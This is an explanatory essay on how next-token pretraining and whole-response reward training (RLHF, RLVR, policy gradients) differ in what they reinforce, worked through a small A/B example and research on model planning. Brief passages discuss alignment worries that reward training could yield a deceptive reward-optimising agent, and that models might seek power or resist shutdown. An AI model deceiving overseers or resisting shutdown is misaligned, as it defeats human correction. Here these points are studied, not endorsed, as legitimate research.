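# Next-token prediction and trajectory-level reward: what each training objective reinforces in a language model

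## The two training stages and a small example

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually train one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In the second, post-training, they adjust the same network to answer requests usefully. Much of post-training consists of having the model write whole responses, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how deeply post-training changes the pretrained model.

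### Tokens and pretraining

A language model reads and writes text as tokens. *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on post-training describes tokens as chunks of words. A short, common word may be one token, and a long, rare word may be several. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

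Step-by-step prediction of this kind is enough to fix the probability of a whole text. For three tokens, the chain rule of probability gives

P(w₁ w₂ w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂),

where the bar means "given". Longer texts just add more factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Both kinds of training work by changing the terms of that sum.

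Pretraining runs the model over existing text, typically 5 to 50 trillion tokens according to Lambert. At each position, the training program computes the next-token loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01 (logarithms are natural throughout). The program then adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. The resulting model, before any reward training, is the base model.

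Predicting the next token well can require considerable skill. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the first lines of a worked solution. To continue it accurately, a model needs some version of the procedure for long multiplication.

A base model has no particular tendency to answer requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. This is a reasonable prediction, since a line like that on a web page may well belong to a list of writing exercises, but it is useless to the person who wanted the story. Ouyang and colleagues blamed the training objective, because predicting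 the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

### From demonstrations to rewards

Their remedy became the standard recipe for some years. It has three steps, and the first of them keeps the old objective.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write examples of good responses and the developers train the model on them with the next-token loss. SFT differs from pretraining only in the source of the text, which is demonstrations instead of web pages. Ouyang and colleagues made sixteen passes over demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The model began to overfit by the end of the first pass, as measured by its loss on demonstrations held back from training, but further passes still improved its automatic scores and its ratings from human judges. So even within SFT, the version that best predicted the held-back demonstrations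 was different from the version whose responses people liked best.

The second step builds a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It learns from comparisons. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and every pair within a ranking became a training example (nine responses make 36 pairs). If r(x, y) is the number for response y to prompt x, and the labeller preferred y to y′, the loss for that pair is

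−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Under this formula, the gap between two scores is the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. A gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring response. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues could shift the scores to make the demonstrations average zero. The scores predict human preferences imperfectly. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on the preferences of labellers whose data the models had not been trained on, the models picked the preferred response 69.6% of the time.

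The third step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A system acts and receives a reward, and its developers update it so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent. In this case, the model writes a response to a prompt and the reward model scores it, which ends the episode. That one score covers the whole response, so it is a trajectory-level reward rather than a reward for each token. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which updates the model using the advantage, roughly how much better a response did than expected. They also added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's probabilities move away from those of the fine-tuned model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

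Labellers preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of that gain, and reinforcement learning added more. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. To limit these drops, Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, so the InstructGPT models learned from a trajectory-level reward and the next-token loss at the same time.

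Some tasks don't need a reward model because a program can check the answer. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function that returns a fixed reward (10 in the paper's runs) if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't. For school mathematics problems, the program extracted the final number from the response and compared it with the known answer. It did not score the working that led to that number. Other prompts constrained the form of the response, and a short function tested whether the response met the constraint. The full set had roughly 30,000 prompts.

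The gains from this stage were targeted. In the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 59.9% before RLVR to 67.3% after it, while accuracy on a programming benchmark fell from 97.2% to 95.9%. Lambert and colleagues warn that this stage does not guarantee a higher average across all their evaluations.

RLVR has since taken a growing share of post-training, and by 2026 developers were also applying reinforcement learning to long tasks with many turns and external tools. In Lambert's comparison, RLHF uses a learned reward, its main difficulty is over-optimising an imperfect score, and it is typically used for chat. RLVR uses a checked reward, its main difficulty is getting the skill to carry over to other tasks, and it is typically used for mathematical reasoning. Both give one reward per response, which is the most important point for a comparison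 with pretraining.

### One network, read as a predictor or as a policy

The network's architecture can stay the same across both stages. In each, the network takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token, but the natural way to interpret those probabilities changes.

In pretraining, the model's probabilities are forecasts of text that someone has already written, so they have no effect on that text. When a program samples from the same probabilities, they determine how likely each token is to come next. The sampled token becomes part of the input, and everything later depends on it. A model used this way is called a policy in reinforcement learning, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each action available in each state.

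In *Lecture 3* of the same course, Lambert matches the terms of reinforcement learning to text generation. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token. Taking an action appends that token to the state, so all the randomness comes from the model's sampling. In classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the next state also depends on physics. The reward model or verifier gives the reward at the end. A trajectory is a complete sampled response, from the prompt to the last token. Its log probability given the prompt is the sum of the log probabilities of the response tokens, each given the tokens before it.

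Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many implementations treat the entire response as one action, while others treat each token as an action. The choice affects how an algorithm distributes credit among the tokens, but it doesn't change the probability of the response.

A next-token predictor can also serve as an assistant without any change to its weights. Marks and colleagues describe an early method, from 2021, that puts fourteen sample conversations with a helpful "Assistant" before the user's question and has a pretrained model continue the transcript. The samples make helpful answers the most likely continuation. In probability terms, the predictions are conditioned on the prompt, which is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing.

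Both training objectives change the same log probabilities. What each makes more likely matters to alignment researchers because it bears on what kind of system reward training produces. Reward training may act like a very effective prompt, leaving a predictor that is now conditioned on something like "this response is rated well". Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, named this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and judged it plausible but uncertain. They worried that reward training might instead produce an agent that optimises for high reward, perhaps deceptively. If the hypothesis holds, developers could look for a safe condition and choose a reward that produces it. With a reward-optimising agent, they would have no reason to expect that changing the condition would stop it from pursuing its objective. Marks and colleagues, writing at Anthropic three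 years later, lean towards seeing post-training as continuous with pre-training. On their account, it refines one character, the Assistant, among the many that the base model can simulate, though they too leave open whether this is a complete description. The dispute is hard to settle by looking at good answers, because a predictor of highly rated responses and a system that seeks high ratings could both produce them.

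### The A/B example

An example small enough to work out by hand shows exactly what each objective does. It has one prompt, and each response is two tokens long. The first token is A with probability 0.8 or B with probability 0.2. The second token is 1 or 2. After A, the two are equally likely. After B, 1 has probability 0.9 and 2 has probability 0.1. The reward is 1 if the response ends in 1 and 0 if it ends in 2.

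| Response | Probability of first token | Probability of second token, given the first | Probability of the response | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1 |
| B2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 |

The fourth column is the product of the second and third. In logarithms, the entry for A1 is −0.223 for the first token plus −0.693 for the second, or −0.916 in all.

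For example, a mathematics problem might have two ways to begin a solution. Most people start with method A, which leads to the right answer half the time, but a few start with method B, which does so nine times in ten. The final token is the answer, and the reward depends only on whether that token is correct, as in RLVR.

These are the base model's probabilities, and we assume they exactly match the frequencies in its training text. Of every 1,000 passages that follow this prompt in the text, 400 are A1, 400 are A2, 180 are B1 and 20 are B2. No real model predicts its data perfectly, but the assumption ensures that any later change in the probabilities comes from the new objective or the new data, not from leftover pretraining error.

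Three numbers describe the whole policy: the probability of A at the first step, the probability of 1 after A, and the probability of 1 after B. In this example, each can change independently. A real network computes its probabilities from shared weights, so an update on one prompt also changes the model's behaviour on others, by an amount that has to be measured in experiments on trained models.

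If the base model answers the prompt many times, its average reward is 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58. Opening A is four times as common in the text as opening B, but responses that begin with A have an average reward of 0.5, compared with 0.9 for responses that begin with B.

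## What next-token prediction rewards

The arithmetic of the next-token loss is short, and it settles what pretraining reinforces.

### The gradient and where it comes to rest

Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total: p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_i exp(z_i), where z_j is the logit of token j. If token k came next in the text, the next-token loss is −log p_k. Its derivative with respect to each logit is

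∂(−log p_k) / ∂z_j = p_j − y_j,

where y_j is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves against the derivative, so the push on each logit is proportional to y_j − p_j: the observed token minus the predicted distribution. The observed token's logit rises, and it rises more if the model had thought that token unlikely. All the other logits fall in proportion to the probability they had. A real training program changes the network's weights rather than the logits themselves, but every weight change starts from this difference.

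In the A/B example, the base model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. A passage that begins with A pushes A's logit up by 0.2 and B's down by 0.2. A passage that begins with B pushes B's logit up by 0.8 and A's down by 0.8. Since passages that begin with A are four times as common, the pushes cancel on average. If the model gave B a probability of 0.5 instead, the average push on B's logit would be 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which would move B's probability back towards its frequency in the text.

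The same holds for any number of tokens. If q_j is the frequency with which token j follows a given context in the training text, the average loss in that context is

−Σ_j q_j log p_j = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

H(q) is the entropy of the text, the part of the loss that no predictor can remove. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's and is zero only when the two are equal. A model that minimizes the loss is therefore calibrated, meaning that tokens it gives a 30% probability occur 30% of the time.

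The formula has no term for the quality of the text. In the example, A2 is a wrong answer, and it makes up 40% of the passages. Even if a network could compute that 1 is correct, its loss would be lowest when it gave 2 a probability of 0.5 after A, because half of the people who begin with A get the answer wrong. A model that answered correctly more often than the writers did would have a higher loss. The base model's average reward of 0.58 is the writers' own success rate.

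### Teacher forcing

The phrase "next-token prediction" covers two processes, and *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that they should be treated separately. In autoregressive inference, the model answers a request by predicting each token from its own earlier output. In teacher forcing, which is used during training, the model receives the real text up to each position, regardless of what it would have written, and is scored on the probability it gives the next real token.

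For the passage "A1", the program scores the probability the model gives to "A", then supplies "A" and scores the probability the model gives to "1". The probability the model gave to "B" doesn't affect the second score, because "B" never enters the input.

This matters because B makes the next token easier to predict. Entropy measures the difficulty, here in bits (logarithms to base 2, so that a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit). After A, the second token has an entropy of 1 bit. After B, it has 0.47 bits. A system that could lower its loss by choosing the text would choose B more often. Under teacher forcing, raising the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.5 has only a cost:

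| Model's probability of B | Loss on first token (bits) | Loss on second token (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.722 | 0.894 | 1.616 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.894 | 1.894 |

The loss on the second token stays at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.469 = 0.894 bits because 800 of every 1,000 passages still begin with A. The change raises the loss on the first token by 0.28 bits without lowering it on later tokens.

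Suppose training still scored the first prediction against the real text, but then let the model sample a first token, drew the second token according to how often each token follows the first, and counted the loss on that second token when adjusting the probabilities for the first. The best probability for B would then be about 0.27. Moving there from 0.2 would raise the loss on the first token by 0.02 bits and lower the loss on the second by 0.04 bits. Teacher forcing removes this reward for favoring tokens that lead to predictable text.

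Next-token prediction also leaves a gap between training and use. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, describe the standard worry, exposure bias, in which a model trained only on correct text has to continue from its own mistakes when it generates. With a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is more than 86%. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept the arithmetic but think it misses the more serious problem. The argument assumes that training has already produced a good predictor, in which case a program that checked the output and backtracked after an error might recover a good answer.

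### Three kinds of short-sightedness

Alignment researchers have often described next-token predictors as myopic, and some hoped that myopia would rule out long-term deception. A 2023 essay, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, distinguishes three properties that researchers had conflated under that term.

The next-token loss gives a model no incentive for cognitive myopia, which means not thinking about the future at all. For example, working out how the opponent could reply several moves later helps a model predict the next move in a chess game between strong players.

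Value myopia means giving weight only to the accuracy of the next prediction. Pretraining doesn't produce this either, because a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) uses attention to read the results of its computation at earlier positions. Corrections from a later error flow back through attention and adjust that earlier computation. In the essay's example, models start retrieving facts such as the tower's location as soon as they read "The Eiffel Tower", although the next word is almost certainly "is" and the location doesn't help predict it.

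Pretraining on human text is consequence-blind, meaning that the objective gives no credit for the effect an output has on what comes later. The model's internal computation at one position can lower the loss at a later one, but its prediction cannot, because the training text is already fixed.

In the first comment under *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a reader makes the difference precise with a toy model. The data are triplets (x, z₁, z₂). The model has to predict z₁ from x, and then z₂ from x and z₁. It has three parts:

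- f turns x into an internal representation y
- g₁ predicts z₁ from y
- g₂ predicts z₂ from y and z₁

Training adjusts f and g₁ to reduce the error on z₁, and f and g₂ to reduce the error on z₂. During training, g₂ receives the real z₁ rather than g₁'s prediction. In the A/B example, x would be the prompt, z₁ the choice of A or B, and z₂ the final 1 or 2.

Suppose that z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, but is hard to predict when z₁ is 1. Training still does not push g₁ to predict 0 more often than the data warrant. It also does not train g₁ to pass extra information to g₂. For example, let z₁ be the x-th Fibonacci number and z₂ the next one, and let g₂ be too small to compute z₂ without help. For x = 10, g₁ could output 55.0000000000034, encoding the previous Fibonacci number, 34, in the decimals so that g₂ could add it to 55. But g₂ reads the real 55, without the decimals, and the error on z₂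 is never used to adjust g₁. The extra digits would only make g₁'s prediction worse, so training would remove them.

The shared part, f, differs because both errors adjust it. If its capacity is limited, training will lose some accuracy on z₁ where that gains more accuracy on z₂, especially when z₁ is easy. So f is not value-myopic. It is still consequence-blind, but only because g₂ reads the real z₁. If training instead passed g₁'s output to g₂ and let corrections flow back through it, those corrections would push f to make g₁ produce whatever helped g₂.

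### How much do predictors prepare?

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, set out to measure this preparation. They write the gradient of the total loss as a double sum,

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i,

where ℓ_j is the loss at position j and θ_i stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i. Terms with j = i improve the current prediction. Terms with j > i adjust the computation at position i for the sake of later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained ordinary models with all the terms, and "myopic" models with the j > i terms deleted. If ordinary models deliberately compute things for later use, which they call pre-caching, the myopic models should do worse. If the features most useful now also happen to be the most useful later, which they call the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the two should do about equally well.

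The first experiment used a task built to require pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number and a coin flip. It must output the number on tails and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers on heads, which come up with probability p. A small network struggles to compute ten sines at once but can easily compute one at each position and store it. With p at 0.3, an ordinary two-layer transformer reached a scaled loss of 0.003. The myopic version reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 it would get by always outputting zero. Even with p at 0.01, when about nine in ten of the stored sines are never used, the ordinary model still learned to store them.

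The result was much weaker for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on sequences of 64 tokens. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a model that could not read earlier positions 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept most of the benefit of context without any training signal to prepare for later tokens. To measure how much accuracy the ordinary model gives up on the current token, they trained a second network only on current predictions and let it read the ordinary model's stored results. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

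In tests of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with model size. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* mentions informal experiments that showed the same trend from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the trend is a better guide to later systems than the size of the gap at any one scale.

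### Planning a rhyme

Researchers have since looked for particular plans inside larger models. They often use rhyming couplets as a test because a writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word can easily get stuck. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the main example. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An internal feature representing "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the second line had begun, and influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the Anthropic researchers injected a different planned word into 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

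Hanna and Ameisen propose two conditions for calling something a plan. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). They tested Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the coming word "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned word, accuracy on those cases fell, and when they amplified the features in cases a model had got wrong, accuracy rose.

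Couplets were harder. When Hanna and Ameisen altered rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the altered second lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. Even at 14 billion parameters, the models mostly planned forward without planning backward.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a model's internal state can contain information about a future word without the model using that state to choose the word. Ma and Rui trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. In the largest model of each family, the probes could often predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. Replacing that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no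 effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept using the rhyming word in the first line. In ordinary prose, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion, reporting evidence of implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The disagreement stems partly from differences in what researchers count as a plan and which intervention they use to look for one.

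Claude 3.5 Haiku and the main Qwen-3 models had already been through post-training, so we can't attribute their planning to the next-token loss alone. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model continues from there. A model training on its own samples would have to continue from the "a" it had written. They suggest that reinforcement learning on such samples may therefore encourage planning more strongly, but they did not test this.

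### A puzzle that teacher forcing fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan found a simple task where the lack of pressure makes the model fail. The task uses a path-star graph, in which d separate paths run outward from a central start node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the start and the goal, which is the far end of one path. The model has to write out the path from start to goal. The easy method is to trace the connections backwards from the goal, since only one path leads there.

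Transformers and Mamba models, which use a different architecture, learned to fit up to 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new graphs of exactly the same shape, they found the right path about one time in d, the success rate of choosing at random among d paths.

This happens because teacher forcing shows the model the correct previous node at every step after the first, so the model can find the next node by looking up the single connection that leads outward. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. The cheat works for every node except the first. To predict that node, the model has to learn the whole backward search from the error on a single token, and it gets no credit for learning only part of the search.

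Two experiments support this account. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a randomly chosen first node, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When the models had to write the path backwards, from goal to start, even networks trained from scratch could solve the puzzle. Another method hid the correct path during training, so that the model had to predict all the nodes from the prompt alone. It worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs the models couldn't fit the training data.

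A model that solved the puzzle would have a lower next-token loss than one that guessed the first node, and by the chain rule some next-token predictor can represent the solution. The failure comes from the training process, which doesn't reach that solution, and not from the loss itself.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, used one fixed graph instead of a new graph in every prompt. They trained the model to memorise the graph's individual connections and showed it full paths to some of the endpoints. The model then found paths to endpoints whose full paths it had never seen, even on massive graphs. Their explanation is that the network had arranged its representations of the nodes so that the distances between them roughly matched distances in the graph. The path-star result therefore can't support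 an objection to next-token prediction in general, because it depends on whether the graph is in the prompt or in the weights.

Mahajan and colleagues found that the original failure remains when each prompt contains a new graph with two paths. Training the model to predict one extra token ahead didn't fix it, but training it to predict which nodes would appear anywhere in the rest of the path gave perfect accuracy. When they added a learned summary of the future to the pretraining of 8-billion-parameter models, scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks rose by up to 5%. These extra losses encourage more preparation, but they still score predictions of existing text, so the objective still doesn't depend on the consequences of the model's output.

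### Prediction can be harder than imitation

Although the loss is lowest when a model matches human text, Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that training aims at more than human ability. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model would have to factorise the product to predict the primes, which can be far harder. Scientific results and news reports are less artificial examples, since the writer learned the outcome from the world and the predictor has to work it out before seeing it.

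Yudkowsky also gives the example of predicting a person's mistakes, which is easier with an understanding of both the person and the correct answer. An actor can portray someone's mistakes accurately without being equally prone to them. Similarly, for the second token in the A/B example, a model might represent 1 as the correct answer and still have to predict how often people write 2. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting internet text is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if a system trained to do it ended up thinking like humans.

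His readers disagreed about how much the argument proves. One called it a motte-and-bailey, a bold claim defended by retreating to a modest one. The title makes a claim about what GPTs *are*, whereas the examples only concern their training task. A network can train on prediction without containing anything best described as a predictor. The same reader wondered whether the essay's last line, which denies that GPTs are simulators, was aimed at *Simulators*, an earlier essay, and complained that Yudkowsky never cited it. On the simulator view, a base model can run many characters without being any one of them. Marks and colleagues' account of the Assistant as one character among many descends from that idea. The example of the primes doesn't count against the simulator view, because a good simulator of a mathematician also needs to get the mathematics right.

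Another critic accepted that the incentive doesn't stop at human ability but objected to comparing the difficulty of "predicting text" with that of "being a human". The critic argued that humans can't get a perfect score at many tasks, and that no actual system has to get one either. Defenders replied that the argument is about the direction of the gradient for a model at about human level, where better inference would still lower the loss. One of them pointed out that the same is true of chess, or of calculating digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he meant.

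Read that way, the claim is sound but limited, because the loss would sometimes reward an ability that training doesn't produce, as in the path-star puzzle. When the primes are large, a model that can't factorise their product can still reduce its loss as far as its abilities allow by spreading its probability over the plausible digits. A later reader added that the question was losing practical importance because developers no longer train only on human text.

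### When models write the training text

Consequence-blindness attracted alignment researchers because it would remove the usual reasons for a system to seek power or resist being shut down. Those actions are useful for their consequences, and a system trained only to match existing text isn't rewarded for the consequences of its outputs. But *How LLMs are and are not myopic* qualifies this argument. A model that predicts power-seeking people will write power-seeking text, even if the character is seeking power and the model isn't. And a consequence-blind objective doesn't guarantee a consequence-blind model, since training might produce a system with aims of its own, and only tests of the trained model's behaviour can settle whether it has.

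The argument also assumes that the training text is independent of the model. This was roughly true of early pretraining data but is less true now that models write much of what people publish. For example, GPT-4 wrote most of the essay's text.

Training text can depend on the model's own outputs without much effect on the gradient. Suppose developers draw 1,000 responses from the base model in the A/B example and train it on all of them. On average, the frequencies will be the same as before, and the pushes on the logits will cancel. Even if the model's outputs affect next year's training data, each update still treats its text as fixed, so training on model-written text doesn't by itself create an incentive to steer. Selection can change the result. If people publish mainly the outputs they like, later models will learn to predict that selection, and the effects of an output will have influenced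 training through the choice of data rather than through the loss.

A model faces a subtler difficulty when it has to predict itself. If a document contains a reply from an AI system that the model takes to be itself, the correct prediction depends on what the model will write. Several predictions might each be correct if the model made them. Data frequencies don't determine which one to make, and *How LLMs are and are not myopic* leaves open what a model should output in this case.

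The essay also claims that larger models often come to recognise, while generating text, that a language model is writing it, because generated text drifts away from the patterns of human writing. One reader doubted this and asked for examples. Another said he had seen it in a large model but wasn't allowed to share the outputs. Others pressed for a reproducible experiment, but nobody in the discussion provided one, so the claim rests on anecdote. In RLHF and RLVR, the dependence exists whether or not the model recognises its own text, because developers train the model on responses it wrote.

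## What a reward for the whole response reinforces

Reward training adjusts the weights to raise the average score of the model's own responses. The weights affect that average only through the probability of each response, so the update changes the same log probabilities as pretraining does.

### From expected reward to a sum over tokens

Let P(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, and R(y) the reward for it. The expected reward is

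J = Σ_y P(y) R(y),

which comes to 0.58 for the base model in the A/B example. A1 earns 1 whatever the weights are, so changing the weights changes only P(y). If ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights, then

∇J = Σ_y R(y) ∇P(y).

No program can add this up for a real model, because there are far too many possible responses. A rule from calculus gets round the problem. The derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P, so ∇P(y) = P(y) ∇log P(y), and

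∇J = Σ_y P(y) R(y) ∇log P(y).

Each term now has the probability of its response in front of it, which makes the sum an average over responses sampled from the model. A training program can estimate it from a modest number of samples. The last step uses the fact that log P(y) is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens:

∇J = E[ Σ_t R(y) ∇log p(y_t | y_<t) ].

This is the policy gradient, where E is the average over sampled responses, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the prompt plus the tokens before it. R(y) is the same at every position, so every token is weighted by the score of the whole response.

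Lambert derives the formula for the general case, in which an environment also responds to each action. The terms that describe the environment don't depend on the model's weights, so they drop out, and the method still works when a response includes calls to a search engine or a code interpreter. The formula uses the reward's value but not its derivative, so a program that returns 1 or 0 can supply the reward.

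Gradient descent on the next-token loss follows the average of Σ_t ∇log p(y_t | y_<t) over passages in the training text. The policy gradient has the same term for each token, but the model writes the passages and a weight multiplies their terms. In course slides from McGill University (2026), which show the change of source on its own, the supervised objective takes both prompts and responses from existing data, while a variant that reinforces the best of several answers takes only the prompts from the data and has the model write the responses. The policy gradient's weight depends on how the response ended, so an early token gets credit for what came after it, which teacher forcing rules out.

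### The update in the A/B example

As in pretraining, a response that begins with A pushes A's logit up by 0.2, and one that begins with B pushes it down by 0.8. The policy gradient multiplies each push by the reward, so only A1 and B1 count. The expected update on A's logit is

0.40 × 1 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 1 × (−0.8) = 0.080 − 0.144 = −0.064,

and the update on B's logit is +0.064. A falls even though it is four times as common as B in the text, and even though correct responses that begin with A outnumber correct responses that begin with B by more than two to one.

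A shorter formula gives the same result. The expected update on a token's logit is the token's probability times the difference between the average reward after that token and the average reward overall. For A this is 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.58) = −0.064, and for B it is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.58) = +0.064. The token's probability affects the size of the update, but the direction depends only on whether the average reward after the token is above or below the overall average.

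At the second token, the same calculation also includes the chance of reaching that point:

| Logit | Expected update from next-token loss | Expected update from reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.064 |
| B | 0 | +0.064 |
| 1 after A | 0 | +0.200 |
| 2 after A | 0 | −0.200 |
| 1 after B | 0 | +0.018 |
| 2 after B | 0 | −0.018 |

The middle column is all zeros because the base model already matches the text. Adding the right-hand column to the logits once raises the probability of B from 0.20 to 0.22, the probability of 1 after A from 0.50 to 0.60, and the average reward from 0.58 to 0.67. It also slightly increases the next-token loss on the original text.

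Training changes the answer after A the most, because most responses pass through that point and half of them go wrong there. B has an advantage only while it leads to more correct answers, so if training raised the success rate after A to the rate after B, it would stop favoring B. The credit an early token receives depends on what the model currently does next, and that changes during training. In pretraining, the target for the first token is a fixed frequency in the text.

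### One score for every token

Those figures are averages over all possible responses, and any single response gives a much cruder signal. When the model samples A1, the reward of 1 raises the probability of both tokens, even though A is the worse opening. A1 makes up 69% of the rewarded responses in the example (0.40 out of 0.58), so most rewarded samples reinforce A. The average update still favors B because each B1 affects the first token four times as strongly as each A1 does.

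Tokens that don't affect the outcome also get credit. Suppose every response also began with "So" or "Well", with equal probability and no effect on what followed. The expected update on these words would be zero, since the average reward is the same after either. But if a small batch contained four correct responses and three of them happened to begin with "Well", the update would make "Well" more likely. These chance effects cancel out over many batches, but they add noise to each update. The noise gets worse as responses get longer, because one score covers thousands of tokens. A correct solution may also contain a wrong turn that the model later corrected, and the update makes both the wrong turn and the correction more likely.

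Developers can give the tokens different credit by training a second network, called a value model, to predict the final reward from each point in the response. The advantage of a token is then the change in the prediction when that token is added. In the A/B example, a perfect value model would predict 0.58 at the start, 0.5 after A, 0.9 after B, and 1 or 0 after the answer. For the response A1, this gives A an advantage of −0.08 and the final 1 an advantage of +0.5. For B1, the two advantages are +0.32 and +0.1. Both pairs add up to 0.42, the amount by which a correct response beats the average. The expected update on the first token is still 0.064 in B's favour, but a single A1 response now makes A less likely instead of more likely.

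PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, uses a value model. Lambert explains that methods without one give the same advantage to every token in a response. One such method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt and is a common choice for training on reasoning problems. Methods without a value model are simpler and need less memory, since the value model is itself a large language model. According to Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), value functions have also tended to do worse than GRPO-style training on language models. In principle, a value model should assign credit to individual tokens more accurately, but only if its predictions are accurate.

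### Joining two partial paths

Crude credit also limits what a method can learn from experience it already has. A discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 essay by a researcher who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, produced a neat example with five states. State s3 gives a high reward, s4 a medium one and s5 a low one (say 10, 5 and 1). A system has made three attempts:

- s2 → s3
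- s1 → s4
- s1 → s2 → s5

The best route from s1 is s1 → s2 → s3, which the system has never taken. Q-learning, an older reinforcement learning method, can find it from these attempts alone. It estimates the best reward that can follow each action in each state. The first attempt shows that s2 can lead to a reward of 10, so moving from s1 to s2 is also worth 10, more than the 5 available at s4.

A plain policy gradient scores whole attempts. From s1, the attempt that went to s4 earned 5 and the one that went to s2 earned 1, so the update favours s4. Copying the better attempt would lead to the same choice. Both methods learn that s3 is the right move from s2, but neither uses this when choosing at s1 until the system happens to try the full route from s1 through s2 to s3.

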